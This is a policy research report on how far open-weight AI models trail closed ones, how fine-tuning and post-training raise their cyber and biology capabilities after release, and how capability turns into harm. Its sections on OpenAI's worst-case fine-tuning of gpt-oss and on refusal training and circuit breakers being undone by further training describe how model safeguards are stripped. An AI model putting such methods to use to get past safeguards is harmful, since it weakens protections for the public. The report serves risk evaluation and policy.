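CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than in general ability. Epoch's results from later in the year suggest the opposite. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare models on a version of the ECI limited to cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 in March (157) and GPT-5.5 in April (162). That put the best open model six to seven months behind in October. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 165 in April, and by October the best closed models were at 171.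 Timing explains some of the disagreement, since the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched in June came before the April jump in cyber ability, and GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up with that jump. Some of these cyber scores also come from only a few tests.

The lag is similar in at least one skill very different from hacking. *Epoch AI's Open-weight models* lists a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open models trailed by about seven months.

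Here are the main estimates in order of date:

| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Cyber ability of open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index since January 2023, ties counted as catching up | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months with ties, 6 without |
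| AISI, July 2026 | 70 cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on many benchmarks | about 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

Epoch's estimate of the gap rose from three months to four, which Epoch described as a slight widening. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the later figure lies well inside the earlier estimate's interval and Epoch changed its method between the two. AISI's finding that the gap narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 is more convincing because one organisation did all the testing, though it covers only a handful of models.

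### Public tests and secret ones

Most of these numbers are probably too favorable to open models. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones.

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how long after a closed model first passed a given score an open model did the same. The lag was about four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies that promise to keep no records, and a badly configured host can lower an open model's score without anyone noticing. But if developers also train for the general style of question that appears in benchmarks, the lag on ordinary work could be even longer than on private benchmarks.

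Averages can also hide weaknesses in particular skills. Partly for this reason, a researcher who helps build the open Olmo models suspected in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Artificial Analysis's index was somewhat unrepresentative, and doubted that open models were closer than ever to closed ones. He expected them to stay close behind only in coding, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check the answers.

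### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that set off the argument of July 2026, is the clearest example of an uneven lag. It had almost caught up with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, scoring 57 to their 60 and 59, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

The two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking skills before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and credits it for each stage it completes toward a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The other test uses the 32-step simulated corporate network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2.

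| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

A model three points short of the best on a general index failed completely at the stage of an exploit that matters most to an attacker. It nevertheless finished the whole network attack once in ten attempts, which the institutes took to mean that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, once someone had given it a way in. (The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a path for the attacker.)

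This result shows K3's lag in ability more clearly than its lag in time. Raschka puts K3 at 95 days behind when its weights came out. Moonshot had announced the weights for 27 July, 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so K3 roughly equalled GPT-5.5 in general ability. But in CAISI's tests on the same browser engine, GPT-5.5 had earned 41 per cent of the points, and K3 earned 32. K3 was therefore more than three months behind on exploits, though these figures do not show whether it was four months or eight. Because closed models had improved so abruptly in the spring, a few months' delay meant a very large difference in what the model could do.

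The institutes called their assessment preliminary. K3's place on CAISI's cyber trend chart is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than other models'. The institutes also switched off the closed models' safeguards for the tests, so the results are a fair comparison of underlying ability but don't show what an ordinary customer could get those models to do.

AISI had declined to predict whether open models would repeat the spring's jumps, but within months they largely did. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in late September, reported that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits by itself. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model to do so five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3. The finding also doesn't show that the two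 models are equally capable, since GLM-5.3 is still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index.

AISI's follow-up is better evidence. On 8 December, *AISI's Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5 (2026)* reported that K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot had published the weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed about the same, while freely available cyber ability had increased. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

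Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base model as K3 and changed mainly the post-training, with much more reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot says it also deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. A developer can therefore shorten or lengthen the lag in a particular skill within about three months, and a general index would show little of the change.

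### How earlier estimates fared

The organisations that wrote to NTIA in early 2024 were mostly describing the lag at that time, but anyone basing policy on their answers had to assume it would last. The Center for AI Policy's figure of a year and a half was reasonable at the time. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that no open model matched it until DeepSeek-V2, about 14 months later. Then in July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch rated as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. By that measure, the lag fell from 14 months to zero in about two months. Under Raschka's stricter rule, Llama was still 71 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o.

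Unlearn.AI's range of six months to a year has held up better. It fits AISI's cyber measurements for 2025 and the private benchmarks of 2026, but it is too long for the general indices. Meta and EleutherAI declined to give a general figure, which was probably the most accurate answer but the least useful for planning.

A more recent forecast is *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), written about six months before that date. Open models' lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to it that reached zero on 3 December 2026. He did not take the forecast very seriously. When he repeated the exercise on 18 sets of scores from Artificial Analysis, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months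 to one or two, but on most of the other tests it had grown moderately.

On 3 December, open models still trailed closed ones. The best open model was 93 days behind on Raschka's index. On the Intelligence Index, which Dborin had extrapolated, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Dborin's forecast of a constant lag of nearly five months was somewhat more accurate than the forecast of a shrinking lag, and it came very close to AISI's latest cyber result.

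A little algebra shows why the straight line was fragile. If both curves are smooth, the rate at which the lag changes is

dL/dt = 1 − (open models' rate of improvement now) / (closed models' rate when they were at the same level)

The lag between closed and open models stays constant if open models repeat the closed models' progress at the same speed. For the lag to shrink from ten months to zero over two years, open models must improve about 40 per cent faster than closed models did, and sustain that pace for the full two years. Extending the trend further would put open models in the lead, but leading requires different work from catching up, so the trend is poor evidence about whether they would lead.

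The trend's starting point is also doubtful. On the Intelligence Index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 matched Claude 3 Opus. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* used different benchmarks and matched DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o, which makes the lag seven and a half months. In Epoch's October 2025 table, the first closed models above DeepSeek-V3 had come out only three and a half months before it, and a trend line starting from that figure would be almost flat.

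Gaps in points are an even worse basis for a forecast, because they swing with each release. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the gap on the Intelligence Index at 6 points in April. K3 cut it to 3 in July. The gap was 12 in October before K3.1 Pro brought it back to 3, scoring 55 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later it was 11 or 12 again. Some of these swings may come from changes in the index's tests between versions, which presumably explain why K3 scored 57 in July and its stronger successor scored only 55. But faster progress at the frontier also widens the gap in points even when the lag in months stays the same. If closed models gain 28 points a year instead of 14, a three-month lag equals 7 points instead of 3.5.

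### Computing power, copying and hidden models

Computing power limits what a follower can train, but only loosely. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, and that OpenAI used about eleven times as many for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. Meta had used more than six times as much computing power as Moonshot to train Llama 3.1 405B, which scored about 20 points lower. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, but anyone who forecasts the lag from chip supplies alone still has to explain how Moonshot came so close to GPT-5 with so much less computing power.

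Better methods explain some of it. K3, for example, connects the layers of its network in a way that gave the same performance with 20 per cent less training compute in Moonshot's experiments. The other explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower who can query a closed model gets worked examples of good answers without having to discover how to produce them.

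American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, describes how the dispute intensified in the autumn. Three American agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) intervened, Anthropic complained again, and OpenAI published its first report on countermeasures. For about two months no Chinese developer released a new flagship, and critics took this as proof that the copying had been essential. 佘 presents K3.1 Pro as the counterexample, since Moonshot improved its model after the closed companies had tightened their defences. Moonshot says that K3's gains came from its own architecture.

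K3.1 Pro is only weak evidence against the strongest version of the accusation, because it inherited K3's base and any outputs a developer had collected before the crackdown would still be usable afterward. The next model that a Chinese company trains from scratch will be a better test. 佘 also reports a common view that distillation helps developers catch up faster but cannot put them ahead. If open developers do rely on it heavily, the minimum lag is somewhat above zero, because they cannot learn from a closed model before they have access to it.

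Measuring open models' lag from the public release of closed models can understate it. Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and both Raschka and Epoch warn that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the lag behind the true frontier is three months longer than the published one. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders creates a similar ambiguity, since one researcher may measure the lag from the announcement and another from the first public model of equal strength. With the second method, the measured lag shrinks if closed companies become more cautious about releasing models, even if open developers make no progress.

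### Decisions to publish

These factors determine when a developer could publish comparable weights, but whether it does is a business decision, and a decision made in a single day can change the lag by months.

A developer's decision to withhold weights can change how far open models lag behind closed ones, and Meta is the best example. It published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and two Llama 4 models in April 2025. But Epoch lists Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026, as available only through a programming interface. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI, a level that closed models had first passed on 5 February. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the best open model on 20 April, when K2.6 came out, would have been about two and a half months behind by the strict rule, instead of five. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the true effect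 could be smaller or larger, but no forecast based on chips or algorithms would have included Meta's decision.

OpenAI also publishes weights, but for models less capable than its best. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, which scores about 141, and two days later it began offering GPT-5, which scores 150, as a service.

Since 2023, Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models and withheld others. It published a strong reasoning model in July 2025, but withheld Qwen3-Max that September and Qwen 3.6 Plus the following spring. Withholding these two had little effect on the lag between closed models and comparable open ones. Qwen3-Max scored no higher than the open model from July, and Moonshot's K2.6 passed Qwen 3.6 Plus within three weeks. The lag depends only on the strongest model that anyone publishes, so one company's withdrawal matters little unless that company would have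 had the best open model, as Meta would have had in April.

In 2026 the strongest open-weight publishers were Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai kept releasing the weights of its leading models, from GLM-4.6 in September 2025 to GLM-5.3 a year later. Moonshot changed its practice slightly with K3, and now offers a model as a service first and promises the weights for a date about eleven or twelve days later. That interval accounts for 12 of the 64 days in Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro.

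Companies have different reasons to publish or withhold model weights. *Axios' AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency (2026)* notes that Nvidia was expanding its open Nemotron models, hoping to increase demand for its chips and software, while the expected valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depended on frontier AI staying scarce. Amazon published a large model, Ergo, on 1 December. These incentives can change quickly. A company that publishes weights to win customers may stop once it has those customers or a model good enough to sell.

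Government policies could lengthen or shorten the lag between closed models and comparable open ones. If the American campaign against distillation succeeds, it should lengthen the lag. The White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk could shorten it if they delay closed releases and give open developers time to catch up. The reviews cover certain closed models and have so far left out open ones, according to *The Next Web's Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Beijing has allowed open releases to continue while asking for more control.

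Raschka's figures give a rough estimate of how much the lag would grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, compared with 93 for the Chinese model K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers had kept their latest weights private, the lag that day would have been about six months instead of three. It would have been even longer three days earlier, before Amazon published Ergo. If every developer stopped publishing, the lag would grow by a month every month, but the models already released would stay in circulation.

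## What a released model can become after its release

People can keep improving a model after its weights are released. A benchmark score from release day records how well the model did with one set of prompts, tools and computing power. Later users may find better prompts and tools, use more computing power, or train the model further. Modification, the third quantity in the chain, is harder to measure than the lag because some of the methods that will improve the model don't exist yet when it is tested.

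### Why a release-day score is a floor

Call the tester's result S(w, e), where w is the released weights and e is everything the tester put around them, such as the prompt, the agent software and the time limit. A government would like to know the best result that somebody could eventually get:

R(b, t) = max S(w′, e′)

R is the maximum score over every altered version of the weights, w′, and every set-up, e′, that a person with budget b could produce using the methods known at time t. If the budget covers the tester's own set-up, R can't be lower than the release-day score. R can only rise as methods improve and prices fall, because the old methods still work. The elicitation gap is the difference between R and the tester's reported score.

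Even small changes to a model's set-up can affect its performance. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a short prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to format its answers. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. CAISI's scores on a common software-engineering test also tend to be lower than other testers', probably because its prompts, agent software and token budgets differ. CAISI described its findings on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2 as a lower bound because it had tried only prompting and had left the model's own safeguards in place.

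However, the floor applies to the score, which can exaggerate what a model can do in practice. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a private test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. A forecast can therefore err in either direction, because public benchmarks may overstate a model's ability and weak elicitation may understate it.

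### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Both use the same base model, so every gain came from post-training. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the gains to more reinforcement learning and to synthetic training environments. Z.ai published these scores in its model card, *GLM-5.3*:

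| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (a harder version) | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| AutomationBench (automating office work) | 26.2% | 48.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (academic questions) | 54.7% | 62.5% |
| CyberGym (finding known security flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
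| ExploitBench (building browser exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, 2-hour limit (exploits completed, of 869) | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, 6-hour limit | 39 | 130 |

GLM-5.2's measured improvement depended heavily on which version of Terminal Bench was used. On the older version, it was already near the top of the scale and gained 7 points, so someone with only that test would have concluded that little had changed. It had almost always failed the newer version, where its odds of success rose about eightfold.

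In cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 improved modestly at finding flaws and dramatically at exploiting them. Z.ai called the ability emergent and wrote that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, so the surprise was how fast the ability grew. The company took it seriously enough to hold back the weights for two weeks.

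Z.ai ran most of these tests itself. CAISI's July measurement of 21 per cent for GLM-5.2 supports the earlier ExploitBench score. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, while CAISI had used its own tools, so some of the rise from CAISI's figure could come from better software. An outsider could make the same software change. Epoch AI independently reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

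On ExploitGym, post-training improved GLM-5.2 far more than extra computing time did. Tripling the time limit raised the number of exploits from 29 to 39, while two months of post-training raised it from 29 to 105.

Time mattered more for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which completed 36 exploits in two hours and 70 in six. Z.ai calculated the limits from typical speeds of about 40 tokens a second for K3 and 115 for GLM-5.3. At those speeds, K3 could generate roughly as much text in six hours as GLM-5.3 could in two. Running K3 on a system three times as fast should therefore nearly double its two-hour score without any change to the weights.

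In the illustrative calculation at the start of this report, each link in the chain was uncertain by a factor of two. GLM-5.3 scored 2.2 times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and 3.3 or 3.6 times as high on ExploitGym, depending on the time limit. Someone who had taken GLM-5.2's June scores as the limit of what its base model could do would have been wrong by more than a factor of two before the end of the summer. Exploits completed in a test are not a measure of harm, however, and the model's benefits grew too, with its score on office work nearly doubling.

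### Who could repeat it

The GLM case shows that the base model could be trained to have much stronger hacking skills, but not that a typical user could have done it. Z.ai had the computing power, the training environments and a team that had already trained the earlier version. An outsider would also have had to start from the finished GLM-5.2, which may be a worse starting point than whatever Z.ai used.

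Most people who alter a model of this size seem to quantise it (store a copy at lower precision), which is simpler than fine-tuning it. Users downloaded GLM-5.3 more than 410,000 times in a month, and had published 37 quantised versions but only 3 fine-tuned ones on Hugging Face, which hosts the weights. These counts exclude modifications that companies or governments keep private, which may include the most ambitious ones.

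Outsiders can sometimes get much better results from a model than its original developer did. Epoch AI's data on small models include an example. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 32B in September 2024, and it scored 47 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version of Qwen 32B trained on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1, and that version scored 62 per cent. Nine days later, researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington and two other organisations released s1-32B, also built from Qwen2.5, and it scored 59.6 per cent.

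Both groups benefited from a new method, training models to reason at length, which was only just becoming public knowledge. Outsiders would probably find such easy gains harder to repeat on GLM-5.2, because it had already had extensive post-training. Outsiders are most likely to make large gains when somebody discovers a new method while older weights are still in circulation, and it is hard to forecast when that will happen.

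Commercial developers also build on other companies' models. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used the open model Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own new model. This kind of distillation leaves the released weights unchanged.

A policy of reviewing each new set of weights can catch improvements that a developer releases, but not those that outsiders make to a model that is already public. Most people got GLM-5.3's abilities from a second release, which Z.ai could have withheld. If an outsider had trained GLM-5.2 to the same level, neither Z.ai nor any government could have prevented it by blocking the next release.

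### Cheaper hardware

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 24 Nvidia RTX 5090s, top-of-the-line gaming cards with 32 gigabytes apiece. Even at half a byte each, they would fill about 12. So for now few individuals can run the model at home at a useful speed, let alone train it.

Smaller models widen access faster than better hardware does. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen3 model with about 31 billion parameters, released that July, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. Epoch warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

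This finding is about new, smaller, better models, so it doesn't mean anyone will soon run GLM-5.3 itself on a gaming card. More efficient models also account for part of the fall in prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. If that continued, the Firefox exploits that cost about $1,000 each in October 2026 would cost $100 to $200 a year later, but running one fixed set of weights presumably gets cheaper more slowly.

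One practitioner expects a longer wait for today's largest open models. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was three to seven months behind the closed frontier, so the home user would be about 21 to 25 months behind, around twice the upper end of Epoch's 2025 estimate. One possible explanation is that the largest open models have become too large for home computers, and that long agent tasks need more memory than short questions do. This is only a forecast, but it suggests that Epoch's finding may not apply to the abilities that governments now worry about.

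### OpenAI's search for a ceiling

A developer can try to find the upper limit before release by acting as a capable adversary. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. The assumed adversary could not train such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of perhaps a few million dollars.

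The researchers first produced a version that almost never refused harmful requests, then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they combined web browsing with specialised data, including practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they used 264 hacking puzzles and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

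The training made a large difference in biology. On one set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the approximate baseline for human experts. Testing only the released version would have been badly misleading. The altered model still fell short of experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

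In cybersecurity, the training barely helped. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On the simulated networks, every model failed completely without hints. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Access to the web helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, problems largely not specific to hacking.

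The team also tried other methods, such as training gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful attempts and letting it choose among several next steps. None raised its scores by more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts improved results slowly, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

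OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) notes that this held even with the company's "field-leading training stack". The test was demanding compared with what most real adversaries could do in 2025, and it was more informative than counting how often the released model refused.

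But the best result from everything one team tried is still a lower bound on what is possible. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their agent software was simple, and further pretraining on biological texts might have added more capability. The cyber data included no previously unknown flaws in real software. A government could also spend far more than a few million dollars.

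The more serious objection is that methods improve. In 2025 gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it was a poor agent, and reinforcement learning has since made open models much better agents. Z.ai's post-training raised GLM's score on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, from 19.4 to 42.5 per cent, while its exploit scores also more than doubled. But gpt-oss has less than a sixth as many parameters as GLM and may lack the capacity for similar gains. Every extra method OpenAI tried failed, which is some evidence that it does. Repeating the study on gpt-oss with the methods of late 2026 would show how far a model's ceiling can rise in a year.

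The comparison of gpt-oss with other open models is more reliable than the estimate of its maximum capability. OpenAI did not give the other models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss added. Even so, it found only a small advantage for gpt-oss in biology.

### Refusals and missing knowledge

A developer might instead try to build lasting limits into the weights, but the usual method, training a model to refuse, doesn't hold up well against further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make such safeguards resist tampering and found that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo them. When OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss not to refuse, its refusal rate fell to near zero and it kept its general abilities. Refusal training mostly changes what a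 model does with its knowledge, so the knowledge remains after the refusals are removed.

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested a stronger kind of safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. The safeguard quickly stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents could disable the safeguard in the same way without noticing.

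Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to dangerous biology. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in one variant a small classifier then judged some of these safe to use in the last stage of training. Keywords alone removed about 8 per cent of the documents intended for the main stage. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, and the models did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

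The researchers tested what the models knew with multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original questions, so they discarded those that other models could guess from the answers alone. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards could withstand.

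This is a real improvement, but the attack was cheap. Each run took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, or roughly $100 if an hour on one GPU costs $3. The same training on a model a hundred times larger might cost $10,000, still a hundredth of the smallest budget OpenAI considered. The result shows that filtering defeats casual tampering, but what a well-funded group could do remains unknown.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the safeguards withstood further training combined with supplied information. They point out that a model adds less in such cases, because a person who can find the passage could read it without the model. This is more reassuring when the person lacks a simple fact than when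 the difficulty lies in combining many sources.

Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining, but did not reduce it for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, then compared them and found no clear difference in biology. If half the data is enough to learn the subject, a developer has to remove nearly all of it for filtering to work, and will lose some harmless biology as well.

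### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, and in a field where harmful knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

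Moonshot also trained a similar version without these precautions, which makes the effect unusually easy to see. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's internal test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |
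| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the precautions | 90.5% |

Filtering out hacking material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 per cent to 19. By Moonshot's own count, it also kept K3.1 Pro below the best open model on this test, which was the company's stated aim. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the gain over K3, and general post-training still raised the share of tasks the model completed from a third to four fifths. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the score on an internal test of long coding tasks rose only from 56 per cent to 61 over the same period, so a forecaster who watched that test would have missed most of the change in cyber ability.

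Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary coding. A model that can find a bug, keep track of a long task and test its own code has most of what it needs to write an exploit. Wallace and colleagues found the same connection when gpt-oss failed at hacking because it lacked general skills. A developer who removed those skills would also lose the coding ability that customers want. Moonshot also started from K3's existing base model, which had presumably already learned a good deal about security, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch.

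AISI found this filtered version level with a closed model from June, so that result is another lower bound on what the model can do. Moonshot has already shown that the same base can solve 90.5 per cent of its exploit tasks, so anyone who can match its training methods knows they can gain at least the missing 9.5 points.

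## How capability turns into harm

A model that solves 90 per cent of a set of exploit tasks has not yet hurt anybody. For harm to follow, somebody has to want to attack, choose to use the model, do better with it than without it, get past every obstacle the model can't remove, and beat the defenders. These steps make up conversion, the fourth quantity in the chain:

extra harm = N × a × (p₁ − p₀) × q × (1 − d) × S

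N is the number of people who would attempt an attack in a year, and a is the share of them who use the model. Those people complete the work the model helps with at a rate of p₁, and would complete that work at a rate of p₀ without it, so the uplift is p₁ − p₀. The chance of getting past all other obstacles is q, the chance that defenders stop the attack is d, and the damage from a successful attack is S. Benchmark scores bear directly only on p₁.

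A high score on a dangerous skill leads to no harm if any other condition for harm is missing. Nobody may want to misuse the skill, or attackers may ignore the model. In 2024 NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter suggested that hackers might not want to spend effort rebuilding their existing methods around open models. The model may also give no uplift to an expert, who may succeed without help, or to a complete beginner, who may fail even with it. Someone with a perfect plan for a weapon still needs materials, equipment and money, and has to avoid arrest. Similarly, an exploit won't work against a company that has already fixed the flaw.

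The terms also affect each other. A cheap model can raise N by attracting people who would not otherwise have tried, and defenders can raise d by using the same model.

### Uplift in biology

NTIA wrote that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what people could already find on the internet. It added that information might not be the biggest obstacle, since someone still has to produce the pathogen or chemical.

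The evidence for the first claim was thin. NTIA's chapter repeatedly cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from the summer of 2023. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). But with so few teams, only a very large difference would have shown up, so the result could not rule out uplift.

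Later trials found that AI helped people a lot with written work. In a trial described in AISI's 2025 trends report, non-experts tried to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). That ratio would raise a group's success rate from 10 per cent to 34, or from 50 per cent to 82.

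*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems that they solved on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several frontier models multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) and raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for novices without it and 22 per cent for experts without it.

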